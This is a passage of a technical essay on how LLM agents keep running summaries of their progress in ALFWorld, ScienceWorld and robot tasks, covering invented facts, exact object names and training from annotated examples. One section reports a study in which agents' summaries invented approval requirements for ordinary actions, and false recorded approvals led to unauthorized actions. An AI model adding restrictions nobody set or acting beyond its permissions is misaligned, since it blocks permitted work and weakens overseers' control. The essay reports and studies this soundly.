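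In ABBEL, Lidayan and colleagues give the model much more freedom. They ask it to include "all important new information" and add, "Do not say anything about future actions." The first instruction is meant to prevent omissions. The second keeps plans out of the summary, so the model can't later mistake "clean mug 1 next" for something the agent has already done.

A plan can also contain an invented fact. In another of Chu's runs, the summary included the step "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki", although the agent was allowed to publish there without approval. ABBEL's rule would have excluded that step. But the rule has no effect on false statements about the past, and the false memory in the Mastermind game arose even when the prompt included this rule.

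*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REAL, an agent that controls a household robot using camera images. REAL keeps a running summary with separate fields for the history, the plan and the current subtask. The history may include both successful and failed actions, but only if feedback from the robot's tools supports the outcome.

Mi and colleagues also require the model to assume that the robot still holds any object it has picked up until it successfully puts the object down. This permits an inference, since the agent may take many steps without another observation of the object in its gripper. In the simulator the inference is always correct, because a pick moves the object into a virtual inventory from which it can't fall. A real object can slip out of a gripper, and the summary would then be wrong until the agent noticed.

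REAL's rule is safer than STEP-HRL's assumption that the target is available. Under it, an agent that goes to the sink without having picked up the mug has no basis for saying that it is holding the mug.

Mi and colleagues reviewed 100 runs of their trained agent by hand and attributed 9 of its 53 failures to lost memory. In one, the agent had to put a dog figurine on "the desk with black handle". It went back and forth between two desks for eight steps because its history didn't record that it had already inspected both. It did this even though the prompt contained a rule against repeating the same sequence of actions.

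A list of rejected desks might have helped, but the agent could not have kept one under STEP-HRL's rules, because placing an object doesn't count as a search. That restriction suits ALFWorld, where a subtask can use the environment's name for the destination. An agent that has only a description of the right desk has to search for the desk as well as the object.

### When inference is useful

Some tasks require the agent to make inferences. In ScienceWorld, the agent has to conclude from a lit bulb that the fork conducts electricity. In Mastermind, a summary without inferences would have listed only guesses and feedback, so R1 would have had to work out the possible codes again at every turn.

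In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) deliberately prompt their agent to make inferences. After each run, the agent writes down short facts that would have helped it predict what happened. The instructions allow facts that the model can "reliably" infer from the run, and the stated goal is to form hypotheses about how the environment works. In one test environment, a frozen lake with hidden holes, a useful fact might be that there is a hole in row 1, column 1.

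The agent then tests each proposed fact by replaying the finished run and predicting the next step using the fact. It keeps the fact only if its predictions improve, and discards the fact later if an observation in the next run contradicts it. Holt and colleagues describe the replay test as a heuristic, since it uses the same run that suggested the fact. For example, "Mug 1 is in cabinet 2" would pass because it improves predictions about the run in which the agent found the mug there, but it could be false in the next ALFWorld task, where the objects may be in different places.

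The agent writes these facts between runs, when there is time to test them. A running summary has to be ready before the next command, so the agent may have to act on an inference before it can test it. One solution is to keep observations and guesses apart. After the failed attempt to clean the mug, the summary could read:

- **Observed:** "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1" gave "Nothing happens".
- **Guess:** the agent is not at sinkbasin 1.

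The agent can test the guess by going to the sink and repeating the command. If the command works, the model can delete the guess and record the result as an observation. If it fails, the model can replace the guess with another, such as that the agent isn't holding the mug.

However, the model must keep the labels each time it rewrites the summary. If it drops the word "Guess" from one update, it will treat the statement as known in the next. REAL's separate fields similarly keep plans apart from history, but neither REAL nor STEP-HRL labels individual statements as observed or inferred. Qingze warned the Pokémon player that its notes were past guesses, but that warning casts the same doubt on accurate notes as on invented ones.

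### Do such instructions work?

Zhen and colleagues do not report testing STEP-HRL without the rules. They tested versions without the running summary, without the division into subtasks and without reinforcement learning, and all of these did worse than the full version. Those results show that the summaries help, but not whether the rules made them more accurate. One could test this by annotating the same expert runs with and without the rules, training an agent on each set, and comparing the number of invented facts and the success rates.

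In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested a similar instruction on a different task, answering questions about long texts. They inserted made-up facts into Honoré de Balzac's novels and gave four models quizzes of 30 questions. One prompt asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. The other added strict limits, such as telling the model that if the answer was not in the text, it should say it didn't know. Each model took 100 quizzes with each prompt, covering ten text lengths and ten positions for the facts. Another model graded the answers.

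| Model | Avoiding made-up answers (%) | Finding stated facts (%) | Drawing supported inferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5 → 87.0 | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 |
| ChatGPT-5 mini | 74.1 → 89.8 | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7 → 91.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 |

The arrows show how the results changed when the researchers added the strict instructions. ChatGPT-5 mini made up far fewer answers, but it also missed more answers that were in the text. At its maximum length of 272,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its score for finding stated facts fell from 89% to 72%. DeepSeek made up fewer answers with almost no loss in finding stated facts, and the other two models hardly changed.

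The equivalent problem in a running summary would be an omission, such as an overly cautious model leaving out the location of the mug it had observed. This may be less of a problem for an agent like STEP-HRL, which updates its summary from a few sentences rather than a long novel. The four models are also smaller or older than today's best. Still, the differences between them are a good reason to test an instruction on the model that will use it.

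A rule against adding facts may also miss most of the errors. *HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, includes a hand check of 100 hallucinated statements in document summaries. For the more useful models, 83% came from misprocessing the source text and 17% from adding an outside fact. A model that misreads its source may state something false even while applying the rule. For instance, the small model in the lock-combination game was trying to use the feedback when it put back the digits that the feedback had ruled out.

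Chu's test is the most relevant because it concerns summaries that agents write for themselves. The agents edited records, published reports and changed code, and a list kept outside the model specified which actions needed approval. Chu counted unsupported restrictions, such as a statement in a summary that the agent needed approval for something it was free to do. In the tasks used to develop the study, most of these restrictions came after the agent had decided, in its earlier reasoning, that an ordinary action needed approval.

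The agents' instructions contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with an explanation of where such requirements come from. The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Both drops are far too large to be due to chance. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before, so the clearer wording did not simply make them ignore requirements.

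Chu counted a restriction as unsupported only if two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 agreed that it was, and they read only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates are probably higher. Chu's change removed a vague hint that had encouraged the agents to guess, and didn't add a ban on invented facts. This suggests that it is worth checking the rest of a prompt for such hints before adding more prohibitions.

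Reducing invented statements doesn't always improve an agent's actions. In a separate test on 37 summaries from new tasks, Chu replaced the unsupported restrictions with neutral filler. The agents asked for confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, compared with 126 with the original summaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Replacing false approvals with filler had a larger effect, reducing the number of runs with an unauthorized action from 24 to 7 out of 120. However, Chu decided to combine the two sets of runs behind this result only after seeing the data.

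## Keeping object names exact

A summary with no false statements can still make an agent fail if it changes the names of objects, as in the earlier example of "kitchen counter" for countertop 2. Once the agent has crossed the room, its latest observation no longer contains "countertop 2", so it takes "kitchen counter" from the summary for its next command. ALFWorld rejects the command, which still uses up a step, as *PACE* (2026) notes.

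### Four ways to change a name

In this constructed example, the agent has put bowl 1 in cabinet 1 and now needs bowl 3, which is on countertop 2.

| Change | Summary | Next command |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Bowl 3 is on kitchen counter 2." | go to kitchen counter 2 |
| Dropped instance number | "There is a bowl on countertop 2." | take bowl from countertop 2 |
| Merged objects | "Bowl 1 is on countertop 2." | take bowl 1 from countertop 2 |
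| Added description | "Clean bowl 3 is on countertop 2." | take clean bowl 3 from countertop 2 |

All four commands fail with the same response, but some of the errors are easier to undo. The synonym still refers to one place, so a model given the correct names can translate it back. An added description is also easy to remove.

A dropped number is harder to recover, because "a bowl" could be any bowl in the room. If the model guesses a number, the command can succeed with the wrong bowl. Merging two objects is probably the worst case, because the summary looks precise and nothing in it shows that two bowls have been confused. If the task is to put two bowls in the cabinet, the agent may take bowl 1 back out.

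Synonyms used to be a bigger problem. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues tested a small agent on task descriptions written by people, which contained 189 nouns and 66 verbs the agent had not seen in training. In the 3D simulator, its success rate fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in unfamiliar ones. Current language models know that a fridge is a refrigerator, but they still can't tell which bowl "the bowl" refers to if there were several.

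Larger models can still get the exact form of a command wrong. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives no ALFWorld scores for ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both models got stuck repeating malformed commands.

### STEP-HRL's rule and the second object

STEP-HRL's annotation prompt requires all object and place names to match the subtask or the observation exactly, and includes the instruction "Do NOT rephrase or normalize names." This rule forbids synonyms and added descriptions, but it is less effective against dropped numbers. If the subtask is "Locate and pick up mug" and the observation contains "mug 2", a summary with "found the mug" still follows the rule because "mug" matches the subtask.

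Numbers matter most when the agent needs two objects of the same kind. An ALFWorld agent can carry only one object at a time, so it has to deliver mug 1 and then search for another. STEP-HRL's special rule for this search, "new mug except mug 1", works only if the number survives several steps:

1. The agent puts mug 1 in the cabinet, and the observation confirms it.
2. The local-progress policy copies "mug 1" into the final summary of that subtask.
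3. The high-level policy copies it from there, or from the list of completed subtasks, into the next subtask.
4. The low-level policy compares it with the number of each mug it finds.

If the number disappears along the way, the agent can't tell whether a mug it finds is the one it has already delivered.

Two-object tasks account for all three failures of STEP-HRL with Llama-3-8B on the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks (82.4% success on 17 tasks, against 100% on the other types). If three failures fell at random among the 134 tasks, the chance that all three would be two-object tasks is:

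(17 × 16 × 15) / (134 × 133 × 132) ≈ 0.0017

This is about 1 in 580, so the two-object tasks are very probably harder for this agent. Zhen and colleagues do not give a cause. Either confusing one mug with another or losing the list of searched places between subtasks would explain the failures. The tasks are also longer, which gave the agent more chances to make any kind of mistake. Successful two-object runs averaged 21.8 steps, compared with 10.6 to 17.1 for the other types.

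The reported averages imply that the three failed runs lasted about 49 steps each, close to the 50-step limit. An agent would run out of steps if it kept returning to the same mug or if it searched too slowly. One could tell which happened from the logs of the three runs, for example by checking whether the agent ever picked up a mug it had already delivered.

Other agents' results suggest that running summaries are not the only source of difficulty. ReAct keeps the full history, including every instance number, yet it completed 41% of the two-object tasks with the much larger model Qwen3-235B. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* reports this score, along with 65% and 82% for two other methods and 100% for its own method, GiG. ReAct also completed just 38% of the tasks that involve cooling an object, so its problems were not specific to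 telling two objects apart.

### When a looser name works

How exact a name must be depends on the environment. In a ScienceWorld run that Zhen and colleagues published, an agent in a bathroom with a glass cup enters "focus on cup". The environment accepts the shortened name and returns "You focus on the glass cup." The next command, "move cup to purple box", also works.

Wang and colleagues, who built ScienceWorld, gave each object one or more accepted names. The program compares each command with the accepted names of all the objects the agent can see. If the command could refer to more than one object, the program returns a numbered list for the agent to choose from. For example, "take apple" produces a list if one apple is on a table and another is in a bowl. A shortened name in ScienceWorld may therefore add a step, but the list shows the agent that the name was ambiguous.

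An exact name can also stop working. ScienceWorld's accepted names depend on an object's state, so frozen water can be "ice", "solid water" or "substance". If the ice melts after the agent copies "ice" into its summary, that name probably no longer works. The vaguer name "substance" is safer. In the water-boiling run described earlier, the agent entered "focus on substance in metal pot", and the environment identified the substance as water.

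REAL, the household robot agent, has a similar problem with temporary names. When it looks for objects, its software labels each one in the camera image with a marker number, which the agent uses in commands such as "pick". The same clock might be marker 3 in one image and marker 1 in the next. The prompt tells the agent to use "descriptive references rather than exact object identifiers", but this instruction applies only to the "New Schedule" field, which contains the plan for the next few subtasks, and not to the "History" field.

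Mi and colleagues do not explain this instruction directly, but their prompt also includes a warning that a marker number is valid only for the current step. A plan to "pick up marker 3" could therefore be wrong by the time the agent carried it out. Their sample output has "clock (marker 3)" in the history but only "Pick up clock" in the plan. The plan does use the exact name "shelf_1", which makes sense because furniture keeps its name throughout the task.

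However, a description has to be specific enough to identify the right object. In one failed run, REAL had to fetch a white alarm clock from a table that also had a blue one, and the plan "pick up clock" would fit both. Adding "white" to a name breaks the command in ALFWorld, but here the colour is the only part of the plan that could identify the right clock after the marker numbers change.

### Choosing names from a list

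Several methods deal with bad names when the agent issues a command. The simplest is to let it try again. In the ScienceWorld experiments in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that issues an invalid command gets a generic error message and a limited number of further attempts.

Shridhar and colleagues' 2020 agent retried differently. It normally chose the most likely words for a command, but after a failure it generated alternatives and tried the top five in order until one worked. Without these retries, it tended to repeat the same failed command, and success in the text game fell from 40% to 19% in familiar rooms and from 37% to 22% in unfamiliar ones. Commands failed because of bad grammar as well as wrong names.

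The same agent had a built-in way to copy names. For each word y of a command, it combined two probabilities:

p(y) = s × p_write(y) + (1 − s) × p_copy(y)

Here p_write is the probability of choosing the word from the agent's whole vocabulary, and p_copy is the probability of copying it from the text in view. The agent computed a new value of s, between 0 and 1, for each word, and mostly copied when s was close to 0. Keeping the opening observation in view helped it name furniture correctly in unfamiliar rooms. An agent that has only a running summary can't copy a name that the summary has left out or changed.

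Many current agents instead receive a list of valid commands at every step. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) uses an ALFWorld prompt that requires the agent to copy one command from the list "word-for-word" and describes the agent's memory as containing strategies, "NOT a list of executable commands". A synonym in memory then does little harm, because the exact name is always on the list. But if an object's number is missing from memory, the agent can't recover it from a list that offers both "take mug 1" and "take mug 2".

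Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a list helps Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* With the list, the model completed 11.5% of ALFWorld tasks, and 63% of its steps failed to execute a command. Without it, the model completed 0.02% of tasks, and 98% of its steps failed. The list clearly matters, but these figures don't isolate the effect of names, because the failures also include bad grammar and commands that were impossible at that moment. The 63% failure rate also shows that a model given a list may not follow it.

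Constrained decoding restricts a language model to a list of allowed names. The model writes one token at a time, and the software running it can block every token that would not continue an allowed name. If the room has only desk 1 and desk 2, then after "desk" the model can write only "1" or "2". This method suits STEP-HRL's Checked list, which consists entirely of place names, better than the free sentence before it. But if the model was about to write "desk 3", the software will force it to name one of the real desks instead, and that error is much harder to notice than a desk that doesn't exist.

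All these methods need a list. Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agent with lists from the game engine, but it failed every task when they moved it to the 3D simulator, where no engine supplied the lists. They also tried filling command templates with every possible name, which in some scenes produced thousands of commands per step. A list of names alone is much shorter, and a program can build it from the observations.

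### A simple name check for summaries

Such a list also makes it possible to check a summary before the agent acts from it:

1. At the start of the task, a program stores every name in the opening observation.
2. After each later observation, it adds any new names.
3. When the model writes a summary, the program extracts the names of objects and places.
4. It accepts names that are in the set and corrects those with only one possible match. Otherwise, it returns the summary to the model with the closest names and asks for a rewrite, up to a fixed number of times.

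The program has to keep the set of names outside the summary, or the model could change them too. Extracting numbered names is easy in ALFWorld, because each is a single word followed by a number. To find "mug" or "trash can" in a sentence, the program also needs a list of object types and common synonyms, or another call to a language model. It should leave general plans such as "find a mug" alone, since they don't refer to a particular object.

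An ALFWorld prompt in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) provides a good starting point for an example. The task is "put a mug in desk", and the opening observation lists 18 pieces of furniture, including desk 1, desk 2, garbagecan 1 and six shelves. Suppose the agent finds mug 1 and pen 1 on shelf 2, then goes to shelf 5, finds mug 2 there and picks it up. The set now contains 21 names. The model writes:

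"Saw a mug on shelf 2. Took mug 2 from shelf 5. Garbage can 1 is unchecked. Put mug 2 on desk 1."

| Name in the summary | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a mug | Sent back to the model | It could be mug 1 or mug 2. |
| shelf 2, shelf 5, mug 2 | Accepted | The agent has observed these names. |
| Garbage can 1 | Changed to "garbagecan 1" | Only the spacing and the capital letter differ. |
| desk 1 | Accepted | The opening observation lists it. |

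The model changes "a mug" to "mug 1", and every name is now correct. But the last sentence is a false memory, because the agent is still at shelf 5, holding mug 2. If the agent relies on the summary, it has no reason to take the mug to the desk and will receive a reward of 0.

A name check also doesn't detect when the agent has chosen the wrong object. Mi and colleagues analysed 4,431 failed runs from REAL's reinforcement learning and found that in 94.3% of them, the agent carried out the picking and placing steps correctly but with the wrong object. They attribute this mainly to the model's vision, which often could not distinguish similar objects.

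Loose descriptions can lead to the same result. In an example from *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), the instruction is to grab a tennis racket. The agent first calls the racket an "elongated sporting object", then a bat-shaped item, and finally enters "find a BaseballBat". The command is valid and runs, but the agent is looking for the wrong object. A second model that compares the command with the original instruction catches the mistake.

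## Teaching the rules through training examples

STEP-HRL's rules on names and invented facts fill most of a page, but Zhen and colleagues gave them only to the DeepSeek model that wrote the example summaries. The agent gets a two-sentence prompt to update local progress within a subtask, based on the subtask, the previous summary, the latest action and the resulting observation. It has to learn everything else, including the Checked list and the ban on inferred properties, by imitating the examples.

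Teaching the rules through training examples saves a page of input at every step, and imitating examples may be easier for a small model than following a long list of rules. But the agent will also imitate any mistakes in the examples.

### From expert runs to training pairs

The pipeline starts with recorded expert runs. The training sets contain 3,211 ALFWorld tasks and 1,483 ScienceWorld tasks. Using DeepSeek and some hand-written heuristics, Zhen and colleagues divided the runs into subtasks and added a summary after each step. They then cut the annotated runs into pairs, each with an input and the output the model should learn to produce. Based on the mug search in the earlier example, one pair for the local-progress policy would be:

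- **Input:** the subtask "Locate and pick up mug", the command "go to cabinet 2", the observation "The cabinet 2 is closed", and a previous summary ending in "[Checked: countertop 1, cabinet 1]".
- **Target:** "Now facing a closed door with unchecked space behind it. [Checked: countertop 1, cabinet 1]"

This pair shows the model that cabinet 2 stays off the list, but not why. To learn that a cabinet goes on the list only after the agent has looked inside it, the model also needs pairs in which the agent opens a cabinet, finds no mug and adds the cabinet to the list.

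The same summaries appear as inputs in the training data for the other two policies. The low-level policy, for example, learns to produce the expert's next command from the subtask, the summary and the observation. If a summary wrongly describes the mug as clean and the expert then takes the mug to the sink, the low-level policy learns to disregard the word "clean", which could cause mistakes later when the summary is right.

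### What behaviour cloning teaches

The first stage of training is behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to reproduce the targets. With s for the input and u for the target, the training loss is:

L = −average of log π(u | s)

The model writes u one token at a time, so log π(u | s) is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. Suppose the target is "mug 1 is now clean". If the model gives "clean" a probability of 0.1, that word adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1. Training lowers the loss, so it makes "clean" more likely after similar inputs. The calculation is the same whether the observation confirmed that the mug was clean or DeepSeek invented that fact.

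In fact, a perfectly trained model would invent facts as often as its examples do. Take a group of inputs that the model can't tell apart, and suppose that a share q of their targets contain a certain invented fact. If the model writes that fact with probability p, its average loss on the choice is:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Training loss is lowest when the model introduces invented facts at the same rate as the example summaries, so if 1% of the examples introduce one, the model will learn to do so in about 1% of its updates. In the earlier toy model, that rate left 39% of 50-update runs with at least one invented fact. Sampling more conservatively can make rare inventions rarer, but a small model also makes errors that it didn't learn from the examples.

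Examples that follow a rule can still fail to teach it if they rarely include the situations in which it matters. Experts presumably issue few commands that fail. When an expert enters "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1", the environment almost always confirms the result, so the correct summary is that the mug is clean. A model can summarize these examples correctly from the command alone. The ban on inferred effects matters when the observation is "Nothing happens", and a model that has seen few such cases may never learn to check the observation.

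### Learning from the agent's own runs

The second stage adds some failed runs to the training data. Zhen and colleagues had the cloned agent attempt tasks, then combined its runs with the expert ones, using about two agent runs for each expert run. About a quarter of the agent's runs failed, so failures made up about one sixth of the mix. The researchers then trained the agent on this fixed collection by offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards already in the data and makes no new attempts during training.

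In this stage, small networks attached to the model estimate two values. Q(s, u) is the future reward to expect after output u in situation s, and V(s) is roughly what a good output would earn there. The difference, A = Q − V, is called the advantage. The model then imitates the data again, but with a weight on each example:

L = −average of exp(A/β) × log π(u | s)

The setting β controls how much the weights differ. With β = 1, close to the value the researchers used, an output with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65 and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.61. The weights are always positive, so the model still imitates the worse output, but less strongly.

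The summaries go through the same procedure. In the collected runs, the cloned agent wrote them without the rules and with some randomness for variety. If it wrote "mug 1 is now clean" after a failed command, that sentence became a training target. The sentence would get a low weight only if the networks linked it to a lower reward, but none of the rewards Zhen and colleagues describe depends on whether a summary is accurate. A false statement in a successful run could get a high weight.

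The second stage helps the agent complete tasks. Training on the mix of expert and collected runs worked better than training on either alone. But the failed runs contain no summaries written under the rules, so the agent gets no supervised example of what to write in most of the cases the rules were meant for.

### Scores and the ablation

The main comparison system is GLIDER, from *Divide and Conquer* (2025). It also has a high-level policy that sets subtasks and a low-level policy that carries them out, and it also uses offline reinforcement learning, but its policies read the accumulated history. These are the results on unseen tasks:

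| Agent | ALFWorld success (%) | ScienceWorld average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDER, Llama-3-8B | 75.38 | 68.34 |
| STEP-HRL, Llama-3-8B | 97.76 | 77.81 |
| STEP-HRL, Llama-3.2-3B | 94.00 | 61.79 |
| STEP-HRL, Llama-3.2-1B | 89.60 | 49.78 |

On ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, the 8B version of STEP-HRL completed 131 and the 8B version of GLIDER completed 101, a gap too large to be due to chance. Even the smallest STEP-HRL model did better than GLIDER there. In ScienceWorld, where tasks are more varied and need more knowledge, the small models fell well behind.

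It's impossible to tell from the scores which part of the design was responsible, because STEP-HRL, unlike GLIDER, has both summaries and shorter inputs, and it also got a lot of extra guidance from DeepSeek's annotations during training.

Zhen and colleagues came closer to an answer with an ablation, in which they tested versions of the system that each had one component removed. Every reduced version did worse, and the researchers describe the summary's role as central. Without the summary, the low-level policy receives only the subtask and the current observation, so it has no record of what it has already done during the subtask.

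This is good evidence that some memory is better than none, but even a summary with an occasional invented fact would be much more useful than no memory. Also, the ablation was run in ScienceWorld, where DeepSeek worked from different prompts, so it did not test the ALFWorld rules.

Zhen and colleagues did not measure how accurate the summaries were in either simulator. Comparing 300 randomly chosen ALFWorld summaries with the observations would be a basic check and take little work. If none contained an invented fact, the true rate would very probably be below 1%.

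### A boiling-water run, summary by summary

The published ScienceWorld run in which the agent boils water allows a small version of this check. The agent issued 26 commands and wrote a summary after each of the first 25. The table below sorts each summary by its least supported statement:

- **Reported:** earlier observations, commands or the task text contain every fact in the summary.
- **Inferred:** the summary includes a result that one would expect from a command but that no observation reported.
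- **Unsupported:** the summary includes a fact that not even the command gives a reason to expect.

| Subtask | Summaries | Reported | Inferred | Unsupported | What the summary added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| Prepare the tools | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | The cupboard contains a metal pot and other items. |
| Fill the pot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | The pot is full of water. |
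| Focus on the water | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Heat it on the stove | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Go to the foundry | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Heat it in the furnace | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | The furnace is heating the pot. |
| Monitor the temperature | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| **Total** | **25** | **20** | **4** | **1** | |

Five of the 25 summaries contain something that did not appear in any printed observation. Three of the five contain the same inference, that the pot was full of water. It first appeared after "activate sink" and was repeated in the next two summaries, written after the agent turned off the sink and picked up the pot. The agent then focused on the contents of the pot, and the resulting observation included water, so later mentions of it count as observed.

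These counts include phrases such as "ready to be filled" as plans. Three summaries contain such a phrase, and counting them as inferences would change the totals to 17 reported, 7 inferred and 1 unsupported. The most doubtful of the three phrases is "ready to be used", because it describes a furnace the agent had not yet tried, just after the stove turned out to be broken.

The cupboard detail may only seem invented because of how the paper prints the run. After "open cupboard", the printed observation is only "The cupboard is now open", but the agent's next command picks up a metal pot. Earlier, the agent picked up a thermometer that no printed observation had mentioned. In another published run, an agent entering a bathroom gets a full list of its contents, while here an agent entering the kitchen gets only "You move to the kitchen". The paper therefore probably shortens the observations,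 and the missing text could have mentioned the pot in the cupboard or even the water in the pot.

All three additions were true. The next command confirmed that the pot was in the cupboard, the agent confirmed the water by focusing on it, and the run ended with a full score, so the furnace must have heated the water. In both inferences, the environment confirmed the command and the summary added the command's usual result. When the stove failed, the summary correctly recorded the failure.

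This run also went unusually well. On unseen boiling tasks, the Llama-3-8B agent averaged 68.9 points out of 100, and its successful runs averaged 45 steps. Inferences are more likely to be false in runs that go badly, so this run can't show how often the agent's additions are wrong.

If the printed observations are complete, the trained agent states expected results as facts. This doesn't break the ALFWorld rules, which did not apply to ScienceWorld. The separate ScienceWorld prompts are unpublished and may have allowed such inferences. If DeepSeek's ScienceWorld examples also stated expected results as facts, the agent learned to do so from them.

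### Why unsupported examples teach invention

Research on news summarisation shows how this happens. In 2020, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* examined models trained on XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles. The target summary for each article was the journalist's own introductory sentence, which often contained facts that appeared nowhere in the rest of the article.

One target sentence, about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London, said the election was in 2016, although the article did not mention the year. A model trained on XSum also guessed 2016 correctly, but in the same sentence it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a politician who doesn't exist. Both additions are to be expected from a model that has learned to fill in details its source lacks.

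The paper's annotators read summaries of 500 articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the additions that did not come from the article were false. Much better models have since replaced the ones that wrote these summaries, but the older models were trained with essentially the same loss that STEP-HRL uses. According to the paper, that loss doesn't necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

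The journalists drew on real knowledge that the article did not contain. The model had only the article, so it could match their sentences only by guessing. In terms of the formula above, two articles can look the same to the model but have different correct years, so the model learns to write a plausible year.

STEP-HRL avoids one form of this problem. DeepSeek wrote each ALFWorld summary from the same four inputs that the trained agent receives, so it could not describe anything observed only later. It could still add details from its general knowledge of kitchens. The subtasks may also have revealed later events, if DeepSeek saw the whole run when dividing it up.

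### Cleaning the examples

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested an obvious remedy, which is to remove unsupported statements from the examples. They took 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital, and two medical students marked every statement that the accompanying notes did not support. The researchers then made a second version with those statements removed or replaced. They trained Llama 2 70B on each version and had it summarise the notes of 20 other patients. They also tested GPT-4 with five examples from one version or the other in its prompt, and with no examples.

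| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the examples reduced hallucinations by about 40% for both models without causing many more omissions. GPT-4 did worse with the original examples than with none, which suggests that it learned to add facts from as few as five summaries. But with only 20 patients and large differences between summaries, chance could explain either model's improvement taken alone. Llama 2 still made more than one unsupported statement per summary after training on clean data, so the examples were not its only source of errors.

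Marking 100 summaries and their 100 machine-written counterparts took each student 70 hours, so researchers use another model to mark larger sets. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small language models summarise news articles and dialogues, then used GPT-4o to mark the words that contradicted or went beyond the source. It marked such words in 43% of the 111,897 summaries. Depending on the type of text, the share was 17% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 64% to 83% for Llama 3.2 1B.

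Throwing out 43% of the data is wasteful, especially since most of the words in a bad summary are usually fine. In Llama 3.1 8B's bad summaries of one set of news articles, only 8% of the tokens were unsupported. Huang and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Tanya Goyal and Greg Durrett that keeps bad summaries in the training data but leaves their unsupported words out of the loss. If the target is "The metal pot is now filled with water in the sink", the loss would skip "filled with water" and include the rest.

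Huang and colleagues also trained models to avoid the marked words. In the version called unlikelihood training, each marked word adds −log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives it. A marked word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. Ordinary imitation does the reverse, penalising low-probability words more. On dialogues, unlikelihood training raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score to 4.75, from 4.58 after training on clean summaries alone. GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave these scores, which could favour the method, but AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, also improved. The researchers did not train a model on the unfiltered summaries, so how much the filtering itself helped is unknown.

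Other researchers show the model a good and a bad summary of the same text and train it to prefer the good one. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) made the bad summaries by inserting errors into good ones. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the faithfulness score was 0.72 before training, 0.73 after ordinary imitation training and 0.77 after preference training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.95 before training and 0.96 after either method.

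The small model's score depended on the kind of error in the bad summaries. It reached 0.77 only when they combined false names with small unsupported additions. With false names alone, or with false names and heavy rewriting, it scored 0.71, slightly worse than with imitation. Lakara and colleagues suggest that heavy rewriting teaches the model to recognise a difference in style. A useful pair for the tomato task would therefore differ only slightly, such as "The attempt to clean tomato 1 changed nothing" and "The attempt to clean tomato 1 succeeded".

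Some methods use the model's own bad summaries for training. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a detector marks unsupported statements, such as a negative ultrasound result that the records don't contain. The model revises the summary and then learns to prefer faithful versions. *SCOPE* (2025) also builds its preference pairs automatically, and reports large gains in faithfulness over earlier methods with 7-billion-parameter models.

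Running summaries need a more careful filter than single documents because each example's input includes the previous summary. In the boiling-water run, a filter that compared each summary only with its own input would catch the first mention of water in the pot but pass the next two, because the previous summary already mentioned it. The filter therefore has to compare every summary with the complete record of the run. After a correction, someone also has to rewrite the later summaries that repeated the error.

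### Robots that learn to write their own history

Robots that work from camera images have recently begun to use running summaries too, and the same questions apply to their training examples. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives a robot a text memory for tasks of up to fifteen minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen. A high-level policy reads the current images and the old memory, then writes a new memory and the next instruction. A low-level policy moves the robot, using the last several seconds of video.

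To make the training examples, the researchers took recorded runs in which each subtask had a written instruction, such as "pick up bowl", and a label for whether it had succeeded. They gave both to a language model and asked it to summarise whatever was relevant to the rest of the task. They also told it to drop details where possible, so that three bowls of different colours in a cabinet could become "three bowls". The researchers write that current models do this well, but they don't give an error rate.

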